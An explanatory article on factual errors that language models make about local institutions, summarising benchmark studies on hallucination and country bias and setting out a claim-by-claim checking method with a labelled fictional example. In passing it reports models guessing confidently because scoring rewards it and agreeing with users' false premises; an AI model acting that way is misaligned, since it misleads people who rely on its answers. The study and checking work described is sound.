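# Factual errors about local institutions in language model answers, and how to check them

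## What counts as an error about a local institution

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a question or an instruction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known services, and people now ask them questions they once took to a town hall, an admissions office or a lawyer. Many of the answers are correct, but others describe a campus that never existed, a tenancy rule from another country or a legal status that lapsed last year, all in the same confident tone.

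### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from *pretraining*, in which developers adjust the model until it fits an enormous body of text. In a later stage, *post-training*, they train it to answer questions, partly by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. None of these steps involves checking a register of universities. A model trained on thousands of sentences about universities and their campuses can therefore write a false sentence that has the same form as a true one.

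*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can be expected to generate falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. The proof relates generating text to a sorting task, in which statements from a mixture of half true statements and half random errors must be labelled valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this task by labelling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, less some corrections that are small in the cases of interest. A model sorts spellings well because they follow patterns, but birthdays are hard because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and other people's birthdays don't help. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a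 freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The year a provincial college opened its second site is much like a birthday, because it is also hard to infer from a pattern.

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to, because the standard tests that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also encourage guessing, because they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

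Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no computable model can be right on every possible input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) explains that the proof constructs a set of "correct" answers designed to contradict the model, so it doesn't show how often a model will misstate the notice period for a flat. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites more hopeful findings that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions, though these signals don't appear in the text of the answer.

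All of this applies most directly to a *closed-book answer*, which a model gives from its training without looking anything up. The alternative is *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents, often by web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, draws only on guidance from the government's website. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. It credits the team's data scientists and better underlying models, so the rise does not measure the effect of retrieval. Many of the remaining failures are answers that cover only part of the question. The omission is a defect, but it is a factual error only if it makes the rest of the answer untrue.

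A model that uses retrieval can give a wrong answer by accurately repeating the wrong page, such as last year's version or a neighbouring jurisdiction's. Anyone checking an answer should therefore find out whether the system searched and what it found.

### Facts that an authority makes true

These errors are usually called *hallucinations*. Here the word means statements that a language model presents as fact but that are false or have no basis. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) acknowledge in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that researchers have not agreed on a definition. Their own definition also includes incoherent text and statements without an adequate source, so a true sentence with no citation can count. Cossio distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether an answer matches the document the model received, from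 factuality, which is whether it matches the world. For local institutions, factuality is what matters, because an answer can match an obsolete web page and still be false.

Whether a college may award degrees depends on someone's decision, unlike the height of a mountain. It is an *institutional fact*, one that holds because a body with authority made it so, in a given territory and from a given date. Accreditations and legal limits are typical. The philosopher John Searle gave such facts the formula "X counts as Y in context C", and his examples in *Human Social Reality and Language* include money, marriage and universities. For someone checking an answer, the context C is the authority, the territory and the date. "The notice period is two months" is neither true nor false until somebody adds whose rule it is, where it applies and when.

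Searle observes that institutional facts come in networks. A degree depends on the university's power to award it, which depends on a regulator's decision, which depends on a statute, and an answer can be wrong at any of these levels. He also observes that some institutional facts have no physical object behind them. A corporation is distinct from its buildings, and most money exists only as a bank's record of it. Visiting a building with lecture halls and a sign on the door may therefore not settle whether it counts as a campus. The *official record*, meaning the register, gazette, statute or decision in which the authority acted, decides that. Searle allows for looser cases too, where a group starts treating someone as the boss with no rule or office behind it. Local customs are often like that and can't be confirmed in a register.

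A question's *locale* is the country, region or town whose rules and institutions it is about. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 220,000 exam questions from 86 countries, has a separate category for questions whose right answer changes from region to region, such as those on speed limits, voting ages, civil procedure and professional licensing. Romanou and colleagues stress that language does not identify the region, since Spanish, Arabic and English are each used in many legal systems. Even the country may be too broad a locale. American states run their own elections, so, as Norman and colleagues point out, a voter who moves between states may face different registration dates and identity requirements.

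A *lower-resource locale* is one about which little text exists in the data models learn from, whatever its language or wealth. An English-speaking town in a rich country can be one if hardly anyone has written about its bylaws. Romanou and colleagues use a related but slightly different test to identify knowledge found mainly in local sources. They ask whether the major English-language reference works document a fact reliably, or whether one needs native-language or specialised regional material.

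### Six kinds of error

Wrong answers about local institutions fall into six main kinds.

- An *invention* never existed at all, like the extra campus that an AI system gave to a real Chinese university in the lawsuit described in Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*.
- A *wrong-jurisdiction answer* is true somewhere else and is given as if it held in the locale asked about. In tests by the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, the model Qwen3-32B answered a pregnant woman's question as though the Sure Start Maternity Grant, a British state benefit, were available in Scotland, which it is not.
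- An *outdated answer* used to be true. The German broadcaster DW found an AI assistant naming Olaf Scholz as Chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.
- A *wrong category* gives a real body the wrong legal status. A model might, for instance, describe a religious group as banned when the state has in fact registered it.
- A *wrong detail under a real name* attaches false content to something genuine, as when an answer cites an actual statute for a rule that it does not contain, a far commoner fault than citing a non-existent law in the tests by Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*.
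- A *rule stated as practice*, or the reverse, confuses what the law requires with what people do. An answer might assure a newcomer that every street trader in a town holds a permit, because the bylaw demands one, when hardly any trader does.

The religious group and the street traders are hypothetical; the other examples come from documented cases. General catalogues of hallucination do not cover these errors very well. Cossio's has categories for fabricated entities, incorrect facts and errors of time, but none for an answer that would be correct in another jurisdiction.

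An answer that describes the wrong jurisdiction can survive a casual check. A search for an invented campus finds nothing, or at least nothing from the university, but a search for the neighbouring country's tenancy rule can find many genuine official pages that agree with the model. Old pages can likewise support an outdated answer, so a checker who stops at the first page that agrees will miss both kinds of error.

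These kinds of error also overlap. A wrong notice period might be last year's figure, another country's, or made up, and working out which can take longer than showing that it is wrong. The person who asked only needs to know that it is wrong. Someone repairing the system also needs to know the kind of error, because newer documents will help with outdated answers but not with a system that never establishes where the user lives.

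### Disputes, vague questions and "I don't know"

Some answers look like errors but are not. For example, two governments may claim the same town and keep separate registers there, so whether a church is registered has no single answer. A model is wrong here only if it presents one side's position as settled. Naming the authority usually solves the problem, since one can check whether a church is registered under one state's law without deciding who owns the town. Romanou and colleagues put disputed events and political or religious positions in the same category as speed limits, because each region has its own accepted answer. That is reasonable for marking exams but a poor guide for checking facts, because an official exam answer doesn't establish what happened in a disputed event the way an official rule establishes a speed limit.

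Other questions are too vague to have one answer. The answer to "When does early voting start?" depends on the place, and a reply that picks a place and says so contains no error. The Open Data Institute tests include a harder case, in which Qwen3-32B advised a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return is due and when. The advice may have been right for some charities, so a checker should record the fault as the failure to ask about legal form.

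An admission of ignorance contains no false statement either, even if it would score badly in an exam. Norman and colleagues restrict hallucination to text "presented without qualifying language", and their examples of such language include advice to consult a healthcare provider. Read literally, that definition would excuse a false filing deadline if "check with a lawyer" came after it. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models on questions about British government services, applied a stricter rule and still counted an answer with a disclaimer as an answer. The stricter rule is better for local institutions. Doubt about whether the limit is still 30 days excuses a mistake about that limit, but a general warning at the end of the answer doesn't.

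### Why readers rarely notice

People who ask about a local rule probably don't know it, so they may not notice a wrong answer. In one of the Open Data Institute's examples, Llama 3.1 8B said that a parent must have a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A court order is not essential. A parent who believed the answer could pay to go to court, get the name added and never learn that the order was unnecessary. Majithia and colleagues describe the harm from such errors as "likely invisible", presumably with cases like this in mind.

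People with the relevant knowledge find the errors. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including DW, assessed more than 3,000 answers by AI assistants to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information, in a fifth of the answers. News differs from tenancy law, but few tenants have a journalist's means of checking an answer.

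Readers get little sign from an answer that it may be wrong. Norman and colleagues argue that readers credit fluent text with expertise, which is plausible, though they do not measure it. Models also rarely decline to answer. In tests by Majithia and colleagues, each model declined between zero and 1.37% of the questions when the prompt contained no example answers. The software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one in 150 valid answers, so the true rate may be close to zero for ten of the eleven models. A low refusal rate is not a fault in itself, since the government's website had answers to all the questions, but the models give wrong answers as readily as right ones.

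Errors are harder to notice when a model is usually right, because a user who has had ten good answers has little reason to suspect the eleventh. Majithia and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on what share of its statements the official answer supported and how much of the official answer it covered. The median for ChatGPT 5.2 was 0.96 and the mean 0.81, so the typical answer was nearly perfect and a minority were very bad. The answers also contained about 14 more separate statements on average than the official ones, which makes a false statement easy to miss.

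Asking the model for its source may not help. Norman and colleagues cite cases in which models gave American voters the wrong date for early voting. When the prompt also asked how to get to the date from an official government page, the models listed pages that did not exist.

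## Which places and questions produce the most errors, and why

When there isn't time to check every answer, it helps to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. That depends on the country and the kind of fact, and questions that don't name a country carry a separate risk. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' tests, in which models answer exam questions or short factual questions. These tests can show where errors are more likely, but not how likely a particular chatbot answer is to be wrong.

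### Exam questions from 86 countries

INCLUDE-2.0, by Romanou and colleagues, is the broadest of these tests, with more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. Native speakers and regional associations helped collect the questions from school, university and professional certification exams, and from licensing tests such as those for drivers. About 78% of the material was new and unpublished, so the answers are less likely to be in models' training data. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

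Romanou and colleagues sort the questions into four types of knowledge:

- *Region-agnostic* questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics or anatomy.
- *Region-conditional* questions have answers that change with the place, such as tax thresholds, legal ages and licensing rules.
- *Region-anchored* questions concern one place and have a fixed, widely documented answer, such as a capital city or a major war.
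- *Region-embedded* questions also concern one place and have a fixed answer, but one found mainly in local sources. Folk customs and minor historical figures are typical.

Questions about notice periods, accreditations and filing deadlines are labelled region-conditional because their answers depend on the jurisdiction. The label covers every such question, however obscure, so a question about a village bylaw would count as well as one about the national voting age. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time on a sample of 100 questions.

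The table gives the percentage of questions that the four commercial models answered correctly in the original language, averaged over languages.

| Model | Same everywhere (agnostic) | Changes with the place (conditional) | Widely documented (anchored) | Locally documented (embedded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
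| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Average | 77.2 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 69.3 |

The biggest gap is between the last two columns. The four models score an average of 14.5 points lower on facts recorded mainly by local sources, with a drop of 11 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 17 for GPT-5.4-mini. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, drop 14.4 points on average from a lower starting score. Both columns cover facts about one place with one fixed answer, so the comparison is a fairly good test of whether obscurity matters. But the labels rest on a judgement about where each fact is documented, not a count of sources, and the locally documented questions may be harder for other reasons too.

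For institutional facts, the second column is at least as relevant. The models got about a quarter of those questions wrong, even though the instructions named the country each question came from and the right answer was always one of four options. A chatbot user supplies no options and may not mention the country. But a chatbot can search the web or ask where the user lives, while the models in the exam had to pick a letter. Romanou and colleagues warn that a model with high exam scores may still give incorrect answers in open-ended use. The error rate in chat could be higher or lower than the exam scores suggest.

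### Questions that defeat every model

Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that seem to be missing from models in general. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, score no better than chance on it in both the original language and English. Of the widely and locally documented questions, 13.6% are knowledge-dark. Among countries with thousands of such questions, the share is highest in Ghana (34.2% of 5,708), Nigeria (30.0% of 8,406) and Ethiopia (25.3% of 2,013). In Iran, it is 16.8% of 7,175. Qatar, Israel and Hungary also exceed 30%, but each has fewer than 260 questions.

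The models did significantly worse than chance on about half of the dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria, and on nearly nine in ten of those from Qatar. Simple ignorance can't explain these results, which suggest that the models tended to choose the same wrong option. A misconception common in the training text could cause this, but so could a mistake in the answer key or a bad translation.

These percentages are also a poor way to rank countries. Each country's questions come from different exams, on different subjects and at different levels of difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues ask readers not to use the percentages to compare countries or languages. An answer about a Ghanaian university isn't necessarily twice as likely to be wrong as one about a Kenyan university, even though Kenya's share is 15.2%, less than half of Ghana's. But the results do show that a model with a good overall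 score can still do badly on a particular place. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy and got 94% of the Turkish questions right, but it scored 23% in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, which is slightly worse than guessing.

### Poor countries, and thin records in rich ones

Other tests also find more errors about poorer countries. WorldBench (2024) tested models on national statistics, such as GDP and literacy rates, for more than 180 countries. *BRoverbs* (2025), which reviews earlier tests of this kind, reports that error rates were notably higher for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. *ListQA* (2026), which tests list answers, reports that models of every family and size scored lowest on African and Asian content. North America accounts for 78% of its questions, so the weak results elsewhere barely affect the overall score.

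Using a second model to check answers may not help much in these places. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model tested fact-checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

Models don't always do better on Western countries. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models, including GPT-4, on wars, leaders, monuments and national parks in nine countries. Its test set, XNationQA, has 49,280 questions in seven languages. Some of the models did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain. This doesn't contradict WorldBench, because none of the nine countries is in Africa or South America. The results do suggest that models can do well on a large, much-discussed country wherever it is.

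XNationQA also suggests that error rates depend on the kind of question. GPT-4 located about 90% of the monuments correctly but picked the right birth year for only 55% of the leaders. The test design exaggerates this gap, because the wrong years offered were within ten years of the right one, while the wrong locations were random regions of the same country. Still, a person checking an answer often faces the same difficulty, because a false founding date is usually plausible.

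The written record can also be thin in a rich country. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties, using census data, local news and Reddit discussions. The best model got 56.8% of the narrative questions right, and none reached 15.5% on numerical ones, such as a county's median household income. Few residents could give that figure from memory either, so the numerical result is a better measure of unaided recall than of usefulness. The news questions are more relevant to a checker, because many cover local government.

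Gao and colleagues found that web search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% and lowered that of the GPT models by 11.4%. Search engines index county newsletters and small forums unevenly, so a search may return something about the wrong county or nothing useful. Curran and colleagues found that error rates in legal answers also differed between three large cities, Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

### Questions that leave out the country

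People often leave the country out of a question because it seems obvious to them. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested which country a model then assumes. Its test set, LocQA, has 44 questions, including the national emergency number, the start of the fiscal year, the minimum age for a driving licence and the length of parental leave. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for countries where at least a million people speak the language natively, which produced 2,156 answers for 49 locales. The questions contain no place names, so the language is the only clue to the country.

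The researchers asked 32 models the questions and let them answer freely. An *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, then recorded which countries' answers each response contained. Its judgements matched those of human graders in 92% of 80 sampled cases.

Simply counting American answers would overstate the bias, because some of them are also right elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, for example. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap that one would expect anyway:

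*US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share of local answers that are the same as the US answer*

The bias is the share of a model's responses that include the American answer, minus the share of correct answers that happen to match the American one. In the eleven languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, against an expected 26%. The average bias was 0.24. Falcon 3 was near zero, and Grok 4 was highest at 0.42.

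The 50% is not an error rate, and much of it is harmless. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. For example, a question in Korean about "my" telephone code produced a list of codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer valid in the United States and in some countries where the language is spoken, but not in others. It answered the Spanish question about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain, where the number is 112. In the worst cases, 6.5% of responses, the model replaced the local answer altogether. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the American one.

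Models also underrepresent some countries that share a language with larger ones. Mor-Lan and colleagues score each country by dividing its share of the models' answers by its share of the test set, so a score below 1 means the country is underrepresented. In Spanish, models give the answers for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States too often, and those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely. In French, they give the answers for France too often, and those for Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo too rarely. The underrepresented English-speaking countries include South Africa, New Zealand and Australia, so neither wealth nor a large body of English text is enough to prevent the problem.

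A country's score rises with the logarithm of its number of speakers, and this relationship accounts for 41% of the variation in scores. The rest comes from other causes, such as how much people write about the country and how often outsiders discuss it.

The results by topic are less useful than they look. Questions about "State and Country" have the highest US bias, at 0.30, and "Law" has the lowest, at 0.05, but legal answers still need checking. The law category contains only three questions, and two of them, on jaywalking and pepper spray, can be answered with a yes or a no, so American and local answers often coincide. Questions about the drinking age, parental leave and driving licences also concern the law, but they are all under "State and Country".

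Models still gave some wrong American answers when Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in a line before the question, such as "Locale: Mexico". More accurate models tended to have the US answer in a larger proportion of their remaining errors, with a correlation of 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with more than 70% accuracy. Since better models make fewer errors, this doesn't mean that they give more wrong American answers in total. The judge even counted responses that mentioned the US answer only as a comparison, so the proportion may be too high. Still, when a good model gets a rule wrong for a country the user has named, it's sensible to check first whether it gave the American rule.

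### Too little text about the subject

One explanation for the uneven results is that models learn facts poorly when few training documents mention them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

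People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare subjects, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had had few, since there was little to lose. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment shows that the number of mentions affects accuracy rather than merely correlating with it.

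Adding more text of the same kind may not fill the gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections built in different ways and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A town that one web crawl barely covers will probably be just as rare in another.

Text in another language only partly makes up for missing text in the language of the question. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small English model further on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. The model got 32.4% of the facts right when it was tested in Persian with five similar options per question, compared with 46.6% for a version trained on the full Persian text. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated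 text did not lower the score, so the missing facts caused the drop. An English-only model, which could do little more than guess in Persian, scored 26.0%.

Most of the facts that carried over from English to Persian were about world-famous subjects. When the model knew a general fact in English, it also got it right in Persian 41.5% of the time. For facts about Persian-speaking culture, the figure was 25.0%, which is about the level of guessing. The typical subject in that group appears 284 times in the English training text, compared with 196,000 times for the general group. This gap is consistent with rare facts not carrying over, but the 25.0% figure is unreliable because the model got only about 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts right in English, and about six of those right in Persian. Oji and colleagues also altered only the Persian text, so their results show a correlation with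 English frequency but don't establish that it is the cause. Their model has 572 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards.

A country's share of the training data is a cruder guide to errors than the number of times a particular fact is mentioned. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) suggests that a shortage of regional data probably explains the WorldBench results, and cites an audit in which material from South America made up less than 0.2% of datasets on average. Yet South America is among the regions where models do best in *ListQA*. Both findings can hold because people elsewhere also write about South America, and ListQA draws on Wikipedia, which tends to cover subjects that somebody has already documented. A checker should therefore consider how much has been written about the particular college or bylaw.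 Models may make fewer errors about a famous university in a poor country than about a small college in a rich one.

### Guessing where the facts run out

Models lack some facts because little text covers them, and Kalai and colleagues argue that they answer anyway because test scoring encourages guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained a falsehood. INCLUDE-2.0 also gives no credit for admitting ignorance, since a response without an answer letter scores zero.

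"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a model that was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering, so it should decline.

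The argument combines a proof with a survey of benchmarks. It doesn't test whether changing the grading makes false answers rarer, so the case for this cause is less direct than the case for scarce text. Grading also can't explain on its own why errors cluster in certain places, since the same scoring applies to questions about Paris and about a village in Benin. The two causes work together, because scarce text leaves models with more gaps in their knowledge of some places than of others, and models that habitually guess fill those gaps with false statements.

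Post-training may make models more likely to agree with users. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research showing that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. If a student asks about fees at a campus that doesn't exist, a model that tends to agree may quote fees rather than correct the student. It is unclear how often this happens with local institutions, but it is worth checking any doubtful fact that a question assumes.

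### Picking another country's answer

A model that has learned the right rule may still select a different country's. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether labelling the training text by place would help. They trained pairs of models on the same English-language news, adding the web address, country and continent to the start of every article for only one model in each pair.

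The models were then tested on 1,700 questions, such as which agency publishes the census figures, each asked about two countries with different answers. The prompt named the country for both versions of each model, so only the training differed. A model passed a question if its preference moved towards the right answer for each country. Training on labelled text raised the pass rate from 6.04% to 7.78% for models with one billion parameters, and from 21.36% to 24.13% for those with three billion.

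The gains are evidence that selection is part of the problem, but they are small, and some of the difference could be chance because the training runs weren't repeated. Model size made a much bigger difference than labels. Even the best of these models failed on three-quarters of the pairs when the prompt stated the right country. Commercial models are far larger and trained much more, so their failure rate is likely to be lower, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

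Labels couldn't make up for missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training data, the models became worse at predicting text from that continent, with or without labels. A developer who wants better answers about Ghana needs both text about Ghana and some way for the model to learn which facts apply there.

*Instruction tuning*, the part of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests, also affects selection. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open-weight models before and after tuning. US bias was higher after tuning in every model family, while the imbalance between countries that share a language tended to shrink. This is probably because tuned models list more answers. The increase in the number of answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Its correlation with the reduced imbalance between countries that share a language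 was weaker and could be due to chance.

Mor-Lan and colleagues call the rise in US bias a "Cultural Alignment Tax", but it may harm the person asking less than the name suggests. A response that gives the Korean code first and then the American one, with both labelled, contains no error. The risk is that the list is poorly labelled or that the reader copies the wrong line.

### The language of the question

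Although models have the most text in English, all four newer commercial models answered INCLUDE-2.0 questions about particular places more accurately in the original language than in an English translation, by 4.3 to 9.7 percentage points. The gap can be larger for locally documented facts, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2% in the original language and 63.3% in English. The older models in XNationQA often did better in English than in a country's own main language.

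Most open-weight models don't show this reversal. Eighteen of the twenty tested did better in English, some by as much as 11 points. GPT-5.5 produced the English translations without a full human check, so some of the commercial models' losses in English may come from clumsy wording or a mistranslated local term. Language seems to matter less elsewhere. For example, the European Broadcasting Union's study of news answers found similar error rates across languages.

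A checker who can read the local language can easily ask the question in both languages. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or concerns a different place. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because models get many of the knowledge-dark questions wrong in both languages.

### Warning signs

An answer deserves an early check if one or more of these apply:

- Neither the question nor the answer names the country, region or authority.
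- The country shares its language with a larger one, as Honduras, Haiti and New Zealand do.
- The answer concerns another country but matches the American rule, such as 911 for emergencies.
- It gives an exact date or figure for a minor institution.
- Only local-language pages or small local bodies are likely to record the fact, even in a rich country.
- The question takes something doubtful for granted, such as the existence of a campus.
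- The same question gets a different answer in the local language.

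## Splitting an answer into claims and finding the official record for each

A *claim* is the smallest part of an answer that is true or false by itself, and one sentence often contains several. Checking them one at a time makes it harder to miss an invented campus in a sentence that is otherwise correct. The manual procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the locale and date of the question.
2. Split the answer into claims.
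3. Mark the claims that a decision depends on.
4. Name the authority that could make each claim true.
5. Find that authority's record.
6. Compare the claim with the record.
7. Note the verdict, the source and the date.

Some programs carry out several of these steps automatically, but a person needs only a browser, a spreadsheet and sometimes a telephone.

### A constructed example

The country of Kestria does not exist, and neither do its laws, its university or its church. On 1 December 2026, a Kestrian citizen who hopes to start a nursing degree in February asks a chatbot about Ostrel University's campus in the town of Port Varn. She wants to know whether she can study there, what it will cost and whether classes stop for a religious holiday, the Feast of the Two Rivers. The chatbot answers:

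> Ostrel University offers an accredited three-year nursing degree at its Port Varn campus. The Student Fees Act caps tuition at 1,200 crowns a year. Students who withdraw within 30 days of the start of term get all their fees back. The Feast of the Two Rivers is a public holiday, and the university closes for it. In 2027 the feast falls on 14 April.

The student named her country, so Kestrian rules apply. Those rules may change before she enrols, so the checker writes "new student, Kestrian citizen, February to April 2027" at the top of the page and checks whether each claim holds for that period.

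If a question doesn't name a country, the checker should ask the person who wrote it which one they meant. When that is impossible, the verdict has to name the place it applies to, as in "true in Kestria".

### How finely to split

The answer contains ten claims, four of them in the first sentence: Ostrel offers a nursing degree, the degree is accredited, it takes three years, and the university teaches it at Port Varn. Any of these could be wrong while the others are right.

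Each claim has to make sense on its own. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a program that splits text into claims. In one example, the program splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's work and his Nobel Prize. One resulting claim is "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and the program then replaces "He" with Einstein's name. Models are fairly good at producing claims that stand alone. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context.

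Claims about institutions usually need a place and a date as well as a name. For example, "The university closes for it" becomes "Ostrel University will close for the Feast of the Two Rivers in 2027".

Splitting an answer too coarsely lets errors through, because a model or a tired person can easily mark a claim with several parts as supported when the evidence covers only some of them. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model often did this.

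Splitting too finely, on the other hand, fills the list with trivial truths. Adding "Ostrel is a university" and "Kestria has a Student Fees Act" would raise the share of true claims in the example from 60% to 67% without making the answer better. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the way a program split text affected its verdicts, and splitting did not consistently improve them. A workable rule is to split wherever two parts could get different verdicts or need different records, and nowhere else.

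Some claims are still only partly true. In Kestria, students who enrolled before 2026 keep the 1,200-crown cap, but newer students can pay up to 1,500. If an answer tells a newer student that the cap is 1,200 crowns, she can't act on a verdict of "partly true". The checker should record the claim as false for her and note that it holds for students who enrolled before 2026.

### Marking the claims that matter

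The student may rent a room in Port Varn because of this answer. Her decision depends on the accreditation, the campus, the fee cap and the refund rule, so the checker should start with those. If time runs out, the checker should mark the remaining claims "not checked", since a reader may take a blank as approval.

A written list also helps people notice details they would otherwise skip. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to assess a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. All ten noticed where the model had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or dates. When the scientists went through the answers again with a list of possible errors, eight found invented citation details according to the paper's table, although its text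 names only five.

Some of that gain may come just from reading the answers twice, since no group reread them without the list. The model was an older one, but that matters less in a test of what readers notice. Someone who knows tenancy law well could probably overlook a false section number in the same way.

### Naming the authority and ranking the evidence

For each claim, the checker identifies who has the authority to decide the matter. In the example, Kestria's Higher Education Council accredits degrees and approves the places where universities teach them. Parliament sets the fee cap, the university chooses its own closing days, and the church's synod (its governing assembly) fixes the date of the feast. Checking this five-sentence answer therefore involves four bodies, and no single website is likely to cover them all.

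Evidence about an institutional fact ranks roughly in this order:

1. The legal text, register or decision of the authority itself.
2. The page of the institution that the claim is about.
3. A reputable secondary source, such as a newspaper or a professional guide.
4. Another chatbot.

The ranking of sources depends on the claim. Ostrel's website is the best available record of the university's closing days, because the university decides them. For accreditation, the website only reports the Council's decision, and the university has an interest in reporting it favourably.

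Secondary sources can explain a rule and point to the document behind it, but even good ones now contain errors made by language models. Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* collects several cases. Deloitte, a consulting firm, admitted that it had used AI in a 440,000-dollar report for the Australian government, then agreed to refund part of the price. The report contained faulty references and an inaccurate summary of a court case. The *New York Times* corrected an article in which a reporter had presented an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation.

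Another chatbot comes last because its agreement adds little evidence. Models often learn from similar text and search the same web, so they can share the same mistakes, as the knowledge-dark exam questions suggest. A chatbot can still help to find the name of a register or the title of an act. Willison passes on digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield's advice to ask the chatbot for the evidence for and against a claim, or for the latest information with a link. The checker should then read the linked document and cite it rather than the chatbot's description.

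### When the record is missing

The Council's register of teaching sites lists no Port Varn campus for Ostrel. That refutes the claim, because Kestrian law requires the Council to list every site where a university may teach a degree. An unlisted branch could exist illegally, but a degree taught there wouldn't count.

Absence from a register is strong evidence only if the register is complete. The checker needs to find out whether the law makes listing compulsory, when the authority last updated the register, and whether it covers this type of institution. A search may also fail because the university is listed under its legal name, a former name or a different spelling. The checker can search for a site that certainly exists to see how the entries look.

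A website whose owner has no such duty is much weaker evidence. Ostrel's site doesn't mention closing for the feast, but universities leave many true things off their websites. The right verdict for now is "unresolved", and the next step is to contact the university.

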